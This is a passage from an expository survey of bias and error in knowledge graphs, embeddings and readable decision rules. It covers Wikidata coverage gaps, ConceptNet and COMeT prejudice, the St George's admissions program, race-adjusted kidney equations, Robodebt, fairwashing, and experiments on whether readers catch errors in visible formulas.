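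The meaning of a missing entry is often unclear. Only 15,240 people in Kronk's data, about 0.2%, had a recorded sexual orientation, and 75.5% of those were not heterosexual. Even if every entry is true, a program that uses only the recorded values will wrongly conclude that most people are not heterosexual. If it instead treats everyone without an entry as heterosexual, its figure for other orientations will be less than 0.2%, far below the roughly 12% in the surveys Kronk used.

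Wikidata requires evidence that a person has unambiguously stated their sexual orientation, or that historians widely agree about it after the person's death. This rule helps protect people from exposure, but heterosexual people seldom make such statements, so their orientation is mostly unrecorded and editors cannot simply fill it in.

Researchers also disagree about what the coverage should match. Kronk compares the share of women with 50%, but past societies kept women out of many of the positions that make people notable. Ripoll and colleagues therefore separate gaps that Wikidata's editors create from those they inherit from their sources or from society. They attribute the gender gap mainly to sources and society. They consider the gap between Western and non-Western artists a product of Wikidata itself, because it doesn't reflect how many artists there are or how notable they are.

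Even accurate data can lead a program to a false conclusion. Kraft and Usbeck give the example of a knowledge graph in which every president of the United States is a man. This is historically correct, but a program would be wrong to infer that a woman cannot become president. The remedy is to restrict what programs infer from the data, since adding more entries would not help.

### General statements about groups

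ConceptNet and GenericsKB are collections of everyday knowledge that developers use in language programs. ConceptNet consists mainly of subject-relation-object statements, called triples, many of them from volunteers on the web. GenericsKB contains general sentences from public websites. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked for prejudice and favouritism in both collections.

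The study covered 329 groups, defined by origin, gender, religion or profession, and used over 100,000 ConceptNet triples and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences about them. The researchers turned each triple into a sentence and hid the group's name so that it would not affect the result. Two classifiers then labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral, one for sentiment (general tone) and the other for regard (how favourably the sentence presents the group).

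If S is the whole set of statements, S(t) the statements about group t, and S⁻(t) those among them with a negative label, the negative overgeneralisation score for the group is

O⁻(S, t) = 100 × |S⁻(t)| / |S(t)|

The positive score, O⁺, uses the statements with a positive label instead. The table gives the overall share of statements with either label and how often each classifier agreed with human annotators.

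| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Sentiment classifier's agreement with people | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Regard classifier's agreement with people | 75.4% | 60.9% |

Agreement with human judgements is modest, especially on prejudice. The regard classifier found 70% of the ConceptNet statements that people considered prejudiced, but people agreed with only 34% of its prejudice labels. The annotators also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.38 for ConceptNet and 0.50 for GenericsKB, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

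Negative regard scores for individual groups reached 17% in ConceptNet and 100% in GenericsKB. But the number of statements per group ranged from none to thousands, and a group whose only statement is negative scores 100%. The highest scores may therefore be partly due to small numbers of statements.

The formula also measures tone rather than generalisation. It could count the statement that nurses care for the sick as favouritism, although the statement only describes their job. ConceptNet's triple about lawyers, (lawyer, related to, dishonest), expresses only an unspecified association. Even the sentence "lawyers are dishonest" lacks the word "all" and, like the default that birds fly, allows exceptions, so one honest lawyer does not refute it. Such statements are therefore hard to remove on the grounds that they are false, but a program that treats them as knowledge about lawyers can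 still do harm.

Mehrabi and colleagues then tested COMeT, a program that generates new commonsense triples. Its developers built it by further training a GPT language model, already trained on ordinary text, on ConceptNet. COMeT produced triples such as (mexican, causes, poverty). On average, about 25% of the triples for a religious group showed negative regard.

To reduce this bias, Mehrabi and colleagues removed every ConceptNet triple with a positive or negative label and retrained COMeT. The classifiers rated slightly more of its output as neutral than before, up from 62.6% to 63.2% for sentiment and from 78.2% to 78.6% for regard. Human annotators saw a larger increase, from 55.8% to 60.5%, but they also rated the new triples as less valid, and the quality score fell from 55.8 to 49.9.

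The small improvement suggests that much of the problem did not come from the removed triples. The classifiers may have missed other prejudiced triples, or the language model may have learned prejudiced associations in its earlier training. An inspector who read all of ConceptNet would not find the associations learned in that training.

### Vectors learned from a knowledge graph

Many programs do not reason with a knowledge graph's statements directly. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that a training procedure produces for each thing and relation in the graph. Bianchi, Rossiello and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Explainable AI*, explain the idea through TransE, an influential method from 2013. For a triple with subject h, relation r and object t, TransE tries to find vectors such that

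h + r ≈ t

The distance ‖h + r − t‖ measures how implausible a triple is. Training adjusts the vectors so that recorded triples get smaller distances than made-up ones. This lets a program predict links that nobody has entered.

Training needs false triples for comparison, but most knowledge graphs contain only positive statements. The usual solution is to change part of a recorded triple and treat the result as false. If the result is a true fact that nobody recorded, training makes it look less plausible, so gaps in coverage can affect the vectors as well.

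A simple calculation shows how a lopsided graph can produce a stereotype. For a male engineer, TransE aims for both of these:

```
person + has_occupation ≈ engineer    so   person ≈ engineer − has_occupation
person + has_gender     ≈ male        so   person ≈ male − has_gender
```

The same vector for a person has to fit both their occupation and their gender. If most engineers in the graph are men, training tends to pull "engineer − has_occupation" and "male − has_gender" towards each other. A man with no recorded occupation may then seem more likely to be an engineer than a similar woman. No triple states that engineers are men, and an inspector can't find the assumption by reading the vectors because, as Bianchi and colleagues explain, the individual numbers in them have no clear meaning.

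Researchers have to look for such associations by experiment. One test in Kraft and Usbeck's survey is to move a person's vector one training step towards "male" and check whether an occupation such as doctor becomes more likely. Another is to search for analogies. Bourli and Pitoura found that the highest-scoring analogy in TransE vectors trained on Wikidata was "woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson". They also compared the vectors with the original graph and concluded that training had amplified the bias.

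Counting the statements in a graph cannot reliably replace these tests. In vectors trained on another knowledge graph, Freebase, the occupation of animator was more strongly associated with women, although most animators in the data were men.

Attempts to remove the bias have had mixed results. In one experiment, researchers added women to the data until the most common occupations were balanced. The program then predicted more women, but the gap between the share of women in its predictions and the share in the data grew. Another team tried to make a person's vector uninformative about attributes such as religion. Some of the bias remained, probably because of proxies, which are permitted attributes that carry information about the one the team wanted to hide. Critics of similar methods for word vectors warn that these methods may lower the bias score on a particular test but leave much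 of the bias in place.

### Cyc, its critics and the reply

Cyc is the best-known attempt to write down common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat and his colleagues began it in Texas in 1984, hoping that programs with enough everyday knowledge would reason more sensibly. This raises the question of whose everyday knowledge they wrote down.

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who did fieldwork in AI laboratories, argued in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) that the builders of expert systems treated knowledge as something they could extract from a specialist and transfer to a machine, and so left out much of the social and practical side of the specialist's work. She later studied a program meant to help migraine patients by explaining their condition. In her account, it mostly presented what physicians thought patients needed to know.

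Alison Adam applied a feminist version of this criticism to Cyc in *Artificial Knowing* (1998). She argued that knowledge always belongs to somebody, but that Cyc presented its contents as what any sensible person knows. In her view, that person was in effect a middle-class, professional man, much like the people who built it. Her argument and Forsythe's explain how one group's outlook can pass for common sense, but neither measures how many statements it affects.

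Cyc's design offers a partial reply. Its builders divided the knowledge base into contexts, which they call microtheories, and a statement needs to be consistent only with others in the same context or in those it inherits from. Logicians write ist(c, p) to mean that statement p is true in context c. For example:

```
ist(law_of_country_A, a person has at most one spouse)
ist(law_of_country_B, a person may have several spouses)
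```

A reader can see that the limit belongs to one country's law and is not a general truth about marriage. However, an author has to notice that a statement depends on a viewpoint before giving it a separate context. Specific contexts also inherit statements from more general ones, so an unnoticed assumption in a general context spreads to the contexts below it. Whoever chooses a program's default context still decides whose view the program applies.

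Wikidata lets editors put conflicting claims side by side, each with its own source. This suits questions on which people disagree about the facts. When Gianluca Demartini asked crowd workers whether Catalonia is part of Spain, their answers differed widely. He recommended asking contributors for evidence and recording their backgrounds, so that readers could see where a claim came from.

Public editing also lets people outside the original group object and make changes. There is some evidence that coverage has improved: the share of women among people of known gender was 15.6% in *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015), about 22% in the count that Kraft and Usbeck cite, and 28.7% in Kronk's data. The last figure may not be fully comparable, since Kronk's data cover 6.5 million people, while Metilli and colleagues report nine million with gender data.

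However, open access does not guarantee a wide range of editors. Kraft and Usbeck note that most Wikipedia authors are white men, and Wikipedia is a major source for Wikidata. Objections can also be slow to have an effect. In 2024, eleven years after editors created P21, the community was still reviewing how Wikidata represents gender.

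## Decision rules that are readable and still unfair or wrong

A one-sided knowledge base usually affects people indirectly, through programs that draw on it. Other explicit rules directly determine who gets an interview, when a patient can join a transplant list, or who owes the government money. Several such rules stayed in use for years, although a person could have read the faulty part in minutes.

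### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began to write a program for the first round of student selection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected three-quarters of its applicants in this round, on their written applications alone, and about 70% of those it interviewed got a place. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded applications and designed the program to do the same, hoping to save time and remove inconsistencies.

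*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that by 1979 the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form did not record race, so the program worked it out from the applicant's surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. As many as 60 of the about 2,000 applicants a year (IEEE Spectrum gives 2,500) may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

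The school's administrators took the high agreement as proof that the program could replace the panel. But the panel was biased, so a program that copied it perfectly would have copied the bias too. Nor could the administrators tell from the agreement rate whether the program was biased. If prejudice had led the panel to deny interviews to 60 of 2,000 applicants and give them to 60 others, a program without that prejudice that otherwise matched the panel would have differed from it on 120 applicants and still agreed with it 94% of the time. A better test would have compared the scores of applicants with similar qualifications and different names.

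Many of the staff had no idea what the program contained, but IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review by some who were worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. They noticed that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that these weights came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Basing the weights on earlier decisions did not justify them, since those decisions were the problem. The reviewers could have checked whether the difference was marginal by setting the weights to zero, rerunning old applications and counting the decisions that changed.

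In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had legal powers to investigate discrimination. They had compared the names of final-year students at 11 London medical schools and suspected bias at several. In February 1988 the commission found that St George's had discriminated. A government minister's answer in UK Parliament's *St Georges Medical School* records that the school accepted the finding and revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

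The program was the commission's best evidence because its weights were written down. Nobody could deny the 15 points, whereas a panel member can deny that a name affected a grade. Yet St George's had a better record than most London schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, which had no such program. Other institutions could, unfortunately, have concluded that it was safer to leave their criteria unwritten.

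### The race factor in kidney tests

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood they filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from the level of creatinine, a waste compound, in the blood. For a man whose creatinine level S is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the equation that American researchers published in 2009 was:

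estimated GFR = 141 × (S / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

For a 54-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the equation gives an estimate of 18 before the last factor, which applies only if he is Black. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the estimate is 20 or lower, so this man qualifies if he is not Black. If he is Black, the estimate becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and he does not qualify, although his age and blood test are the same.

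The factor effectively lowers the limit for Black patients from 20 to 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159). A man whose kidney function falls by two points a year would reach the lower limit about 16 months later, and that delay alone would put him behind other patients on the list.

The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the variables that best predicted measured GFR, and race was one of them, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. In the development sample of 8,254 people (*Kidney function estimation equations*), Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average than others with the same creatinine level, age and sex. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes the conjecture behind the adjustment, that Black Americans have more muscle and so produce more creatinine. An earlier equation, from 1999, also had a race factor. It relied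 partly on studies with few Black patients, according to the Associated Press' *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

Any doctor could look up the number 1.159, but the equation did not include the conjecture about muscle behind it. It also didn't define who counts as Black, for instance whether a patient with one Black parent does. A doctor who suspected that a slightly built Black patient had no extra muscle could change only the race term.

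The factor also made estimates less accurate near the point where it mattered. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* compared estimates with direct measurements in Black patients whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45. The measured average was 31.8, while the equation gave 34.9 with the factor and 30.1 without it, so the estimate without the factor was closer for this group.

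A lower estimate can also harm patients, because doctors may reduce or withhold some drugs when the kidneys seem weak. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that dropping this one factor would put 981,038 more Black adults in the range for chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. Some of these people may have had healthier kidneys than the new estimate suggested, so the increase is not a count of missed diagnoses.

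In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) listed 13 clinical tools that adjusted their results for race. One estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean and gave lower chances to Black and Hispanic women. The research behind it had also linked success to marital status and type of insurance, but its developers left those out. Vyas and colleagues recommended asking three questions about each adjustment, none of which can be answered from the formula alone: whether the evidence for it is sound, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism, and whether it would reduce or increase health inequities.

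In 2021 researchers published a new equation, fitted without race. For the same man it is:

estimated GFR = 142 × (S / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

His estimate is now 19.2 whatever his race, and he qualifies. For a Black patient this is lower than before, and for anyone else it is higher. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the 2021 equation tends to underestimate GFR slightly for Black people and overestimate it slightly for others, and that the 2009 equation is more accurate for people who are not Black. Removing race therefore redistributed the errors without eliminating them. The review adds that the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, without separate values for Black people, and recommends wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood, because it does not depend on race.

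American transplant authorities also tried to repair past harm. From January 2023, they required hospitals to search old records for Black patients who would have qualified earlier under a race-free calculation and to credit them with the lost waiting time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 patients had received credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The policy coincided with an immediate rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others.

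Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit, according to the Associated Press. Some had learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed. In other cases, a hospital may have lacked the staff to find years-old test results, which were often held by a different health system. Anyone can recalculate an estimate without the factor, but only if the original creatinine result still exists.

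The change is still incomplete. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from such tools. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for the 2021 equation to replace an older one, Cockcroft-Gault, in decisions about drug doses. The developers of Cockcroft-Gault used data from only 249 white men, but the formula has no race term, so a reader who only checked for one would find nothing to object to.

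### Robodebt and the averaged year

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a simple calculation to claim back welfare payments. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. But Australian law based these benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

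Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights. In the other 13 she earned nothing and claimed a benefit. Her income for the year was 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. To keep the figures simple, assume the benefit is 500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | 0 | 1,000 |
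| Benefit due each fortnight | 500 | 50 |
| Benefit received each fortnight | 500 | 500 |
| Supposed debt over 13 fortnights | 0 | 5,850 |

She reported her income correctly and received the right amount, yet the calculation produces a debt of 5,850 dollars. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule assumes that people earn the same amount every fortnight. That is least likely to be true of people who move in and out of work, who are also the people who tend to claim benefits for part of a year.

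The government asked people to explain why its figures differed from theirs, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they did not, it could use the average. This worked like a default rule, because the government assumed a person's earnings were even unless the person proved otherwise.

In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. The following year it agreed to refund about 721 million Australian dollars for some 470,000 debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful.

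Robodebt applied a bad rule consistently. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes a different problem in Colorado, where the official regulations were public but programmers mistranslated more than 900 rules when they coded the state's benefits system. An applicant could study the regulations and still be unable to predict the decision, much as someone in Ana's office could read that the limit is 1,000 while the program applies a limit of 800.

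### Proxies

The program at St George's used surnames and birthplaces as proxies, or stand-ins, for race, and its code at least had a category for the result. Other rules have the same effect without any such category. Here is one that a lender might use:

```
approve(X) if monthly_income(X, M), M >= 1500,
              and X does not live in Northside
```

Imagine 1,000 applicants who all earn enough, half of them from group A and half from group B.

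| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in Northside | 100 | 400 |
| Live elsewhere | 400 | 100 |
| Share approved | 80% | 20% |

The rule does not mention the groups, but group A's approval rate is 60 percentage points higher than group B's. Anyone who guesses that a Northside applicant belongs to group B will be right four times out of five. If the lender deletes group membership from its files, every decision stays the same, but an inspector can no longer calculate the bottom row of the table.

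Suppose also that 90% of applicants would repay a loan, whichever group they belong to and wherever they live. Then the condition about Northside doesn't help the lender predict repayment. Because of it, the lender refuses 450 people who would have repaid, and 360 of them are from group B.

Unequal approval rates do not by themselves prove that a rule is unfair. If people in Northside did repay less often, the lender would have some argument for the condition, although each applicant's own debts would probably be a better guide than their address. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, describes a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Nice clothes may go with a higher income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll argues that a proper review should reject such a model. To judge a suspected proxy, an inspector therefore has to look outside the rule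 to find out how the attribute is distributed between the groups and whether it has any real connection with the rule's purpose.

This is why the Commission for Racial Equality recommended that the medical school application form include a question on racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that minority applicants would have to identify themselves to be protected. But without the answers, nobody could compare the minority share of applicants with the minority share of students.

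### A fair-looking list in front of an unfair model

An organisation may also publish a readable rule other than the one it uses. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company could do this with a model whose workings are hidden. In their scenario, a group of people complain about the model's decisions and demand an explanation, and the company replies with a short list of if-then rules that gives mostly the same answers as the model but looks fairer.

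Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K

Here, error is the share of complainants for whom the list and the hidden model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' shares of favourable answers, which is 0.60 in the Northside example. K is the number of rules, and λ sets the penalty for a long list. The company chooses β, between 0 and 1. A higher value makes the search favour lists that look fair over lists that match the model. LaundryML produces many lists, so the company can pick the one that suits it best.

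The researchers tried this on two well-known datasets, one from the US census and one about offenders in Florida. They also used an auditing program to rank the attributes by how much they influenced each model's answers.

| | Census data | Offender data |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Income above $50,000 | A new offence within two years |
| Sensitive attribute | Gender | Race |
| Unfairness of the hidden model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
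| Unfairness of the chosen list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Agreement between list and model | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Rank of the sensitive attribute in the model | 2nd | 5th |
| Rank of the sensitive attribute in the list | Last | 13th |

The result for the offender data is weaker than it looks, since the list gives the wrong answer for one person in four and a complainant could use those cases to challenge it. The census result is more worrying because 91% agreement sounds convincing.

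High agreement is reassuring only if the remaining disagreement is small compared with the unfairness an inspector is looking for. If two groups are the same size, changing 9.2% of the decisions can shift the difference between their rates by up to 0.184. The hidden model's unfairness was 0.13, so a list with this level of agreement could conceal all of it.

Misleading one person at a time is even easier, because the list has to match only the decision about that person and look fair among similar people. In the census data, the researchers tried this for 2,634 women whose income the model had predicted to be low. With β at 0.9, they found a list with no measured unfairness for each woman.

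Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, extended the tests to four datasets and four types of hidden model. They could generally produce explanations that were less than half as unfair as the hidden model and agreed with it at least 81% of the time on the offender data and 90% on the others. The credit card default dataset is a poor test because the hidden models' unfairness on it was at most 0.04.

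An explanation tailored to one set of complainants matched the model about as well for people outside that set, and it also matched other models trained for the same task. The researchers had expected it to fit other people badly, which would have helped inspectors detect it. They concluded that a drop in agreement is not a workable warning sign and proposed instead calculating the range of unfairness among all the explanations that match the model closely. If some of these look fair and others very unfair, an inspector should not trust the one the company has chosen. This range measures how much room there is for deception, but it does not prove that anyone has deceived.

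Another approach is to check the direction of the disagreements between the published list and the lender's actual decisions. Suppose the lender keeps its condition about Northside secret and publishes a different list. This list shows refusals for 50 people in group A whom the lender approved, and approvals for 50 in group B whom it refused. The apparent difference between the groups falls from 60 to 40 points. Comparing agreement rates would not detect this, because the list agrees with the lender on 90% of people in each group. But all the disagreements in group A are false refusals and all those in group B are false approvals, a pattern that honest simplification is unlikely to produce.

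In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022) built a detector that looks for differences of this kind. They reported that it still worked when the company knew about it and tried to avoid detection. The detector needs the hidden model's real decisions for people whose group is known. An inspector who has those decisions can also calculate the model's unfairness without the published list.

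### Rules that can be inspected and rules that somebody has inspected

Even when a rule is in a readable form and people have access to it, whether anyone entitled to object has inspected it depends on particular people and what they were able to do. At St George's, the staff who reviewed the program found the suspicious weights but accepted its author's assurance, whereas the commission had the power to investigate the school and make a formal finding. For kidney patients, the number was public for years, but doctors were the ones who routinely used it, and the patients who lost time often did not know that the calculation included their race.

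In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several Robodebt cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The people in those cases won, but the government kept using the same calculation on others for another two years.

Kroll argues that a system is opaque because of the power relations between the people who control it and the people it affects, not because it is technically complex. The rules in these cases support that claim, since complexity cannot explain why multiplying by 1.159 or dividing by 26 went unchallenged for so long. The rules are too simple to test his further claim that no system has to be inscrutable. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson similarly objects that public debate concentrates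 on opacity when accountability is a social practice.

Kroll recommends that organisations disclose the assumptions and choices behind a system and why they think it is fit for purpose, instead of only explaining individual decisions. In the case of Robodebt, an explanation of one debt would have shown 26,000 divided by 26, which is correct arithmetic. A published statement that the scheme assumed even earnings throughout the year would have given every casual worker who read it a reason to object.

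## Whether people find errors when they can read everything

Casual workers would probably have recognised Robodebt's assumption as false, but in other cases readers have less information to judge by. Designers have often assumed that people who can see how a system works will catch its mistakes. Several experiments have tested this by giving people a readable formula, rule or ontology and asking them to predict its output or judge whether it is right.

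### Pricing flats with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model was a linear formula, which multiplies each feature of a flat by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used six more features, such as distance from the subway. Some participants saw the numbers in the formula and others saw only the price it produced. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every flat, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

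The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice flats, they went through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group estimated prices without a model. The last two flats were traps. One was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it priced this flat 700,000 dollars above the same flat with one bathroom.

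People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. They reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not follow its predictions more closely. On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not, so they were worse at correcting the mistake. On the other trap, a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price, but those who saw a formula made larger errors in estimating what the flat had sold for.

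A second experiment with 750 new participants divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and got much the same results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who were busy with the numbers in the formula overlooked the flat's odd layout. The order of the questions may have added to the problem, because participants gave their own estimate of the price with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the formula had guessed the prediction accurately, so they were looking at a figure that was too high for the flat. Those who couldn't see it apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower than the model's actual prediction, and this helped them make better estimates of their own.

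The third experiment fits this account. Its 999 participants priced all twelve flats before they knew there would be a model, and could see their first estimate when they revised it. Seeing the formula made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, the researchers stopped asking participants to guess the model's prediction, and showed half of them a message in red saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula again did worse than those who didn't see it. The message improved the estimates of both groups, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

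Overload is a slightly surprising explanation, because the fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula, which gave participants little to take in. None of the four experiments directly measured whether participants had noticed the third bathroom. Before they had any results, the researchers also suggested that people might follow a model more when they understand how it gets its answer. The red message is some evidence against this, since people who trusted the formula for that reason would presumably have kept trusting it.

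The researchers easily found the flaw by reading the formula. They saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms and designed the traps around this, which they point out would have been harder with a hidden model. But they were looking for a weakness, while the participants were pricing one flat after another. An official who applies the benefits rule to a pile of applications is in much the same position as the participants, so the experiments give a reason to expect that the official would spot few errors. They did not test anyone whose task, like the researchers' or an auditor's, was to look for what a rule gets wrong.

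The experiments also used only one kind of model and one subject. The participants were lay people who received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of how accurate their estimates were. Estate agents with their own money at stake might have noticed the bathrooms.

### A justification that is easy to misjudge

Ontologies put a different demand on readers, who have to follow logical steps as well as weigh up numbers. A justification, the smallest set of statements that is enough for a conclusion, may have only a few lines and still be very hard to follow. Matthew Horridge and colleagues (2011), in *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications*, proposed a way to score how hard a justification is and tested the scores on people who use OWL. One of their examples goes roughly like this, in simplified form:

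```
1  Anything that has only high violence levels is R-rated.
2  Everything R-rated is a film.
3  Anything that has a violence level is a film.
4  No person is a film.
```

It follows that there are no people, even though the lines about violence levels seem to have nothing to do with people. Any person, say Ana, either has a violence level or does not.

- If she has one, she is a film, by line 3.
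- If she has none, then she has no violence level that isn't high. That is all "only" requires in OWL, so she is R-rated by line 1 and a film by line 2.

She is a film in both cases, but line 4 rules that out. The four lines can be true together only if no people exist.

The difficulty comes from the word "only". In ordinary English, a shop that sells only shoes sells some shoes, but in OWL a shop that sells nothing also counts as selling only shoes. Whoever wrote line 1 presumably meant things with at least one violence level, and adding that condition would remove the problem.

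Paul Warren and colleagues (2014) examined the logical constructs behind OWL more systematically in *The Usability of Description Logics*. Their participants had no difficulty with most of the commonly used constructs, but misconceptions about a few were widespread. The time people needed to confirm an inference depended on how many steps it had and how complex its relations were.

Misjudging an inference differs slightly from missing an error. A reasoner draws the inference correctly, but an editor still has to decide which line is false, as in the whale example. Someone who cannot see how line 1 contributes may well delete line 4, the most obvious mention of people, and leave an ontology in which everything, including Ana, is a film.

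### Longer rules can seem more convincing

If-then rules are easier to read than OWL, but people may accept a rule for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim tested the common belief that people prefer short rules. They used learning programs to generate pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered a similar number of cases and were mostly similar in accuracy. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom with a certain smell is edible. The long one was that a mushroom is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

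Workers on a crowdsourcing site, paid 7 cents per judgement, rated on a five-step scale which rule in each pair was more plausible. The table shows how rule length correlated with their preference. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and a positive one means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgements | Correlation | Correlation after a test on "and" |
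|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | Not tested |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | Not tested |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People preferred longer rules about two of the four subjects, cities and mushrooms, and showed no significant preference about the other two, traffic and films.

One possible reason people prefer longer rules is that they misread "and". In everyday speech, "he invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that every guest was both, so a reader may think that each extra condition makes a rule cover more cases, when it can only narrow the rule. To check this, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave a second group of participants test questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all hold at once. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared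 for rules about cities but mostly remained for rules about mushrooms.

The entry quiz results may be the more useful finding for anyone who relies on readable rules. With the extra questions, the share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. A substantial minority of ordinary readers apparently cannot be relied on to read "and" as the rule's author meant it. The higher failure rates also made the second group more select, so the two columns of the table are not directly comparable.

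Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules to a result in psychology. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken former philosophy student called Linda, and 85% of people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The parallel with rules is imperfect because adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule can make its conclusion more reliable. For example, the mushroom rule would be more reliable if it also required that somebody had eaten one and survived. The participants who compared the rules did not know that the two were about equally accurate, so preferring the longer one was not necessarily a mistake.

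Another experiment did give people the figures, for rules about films. In one pair of rules, the rule that English-language films are bad was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. The rule that English-language films released in 2010 are bad was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. Across the pairs, people leaned towards the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), and the number of films behind it had no significant effect. But with only 55 films, the second rule's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 66%, so a difference of one percentage point doesn't show that it is the better rule.

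Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether people find smaller models easier to understand, and Fürnkranz and colleagues think this is partly because the studies measured different things. They call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when applying it to new cases, and plausible if people accept it. In studies that timed people or marked their answers, people mostly did better with smaller models. Studies that asked for opinions had mixed results. In one, 100 students rated larger models as easier to understand when the subject was employment, which they knew about, but smaller ones when it was contact lenses, which they didn't. In another, doctors rejected rules because they found them too short.

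An inspector needs to know whether a rule is correct, and neither quality guarantees that. The crowdsourcing experiments deliberately used topics that participants could not judge reliably, and participants were told that they did not have to check the facts. The results therefore show what readers find believable when they have little other information. A doctor reading MYCIN's rules knew much more about the topic and could object on medical grounds.

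### XCON's maintainers

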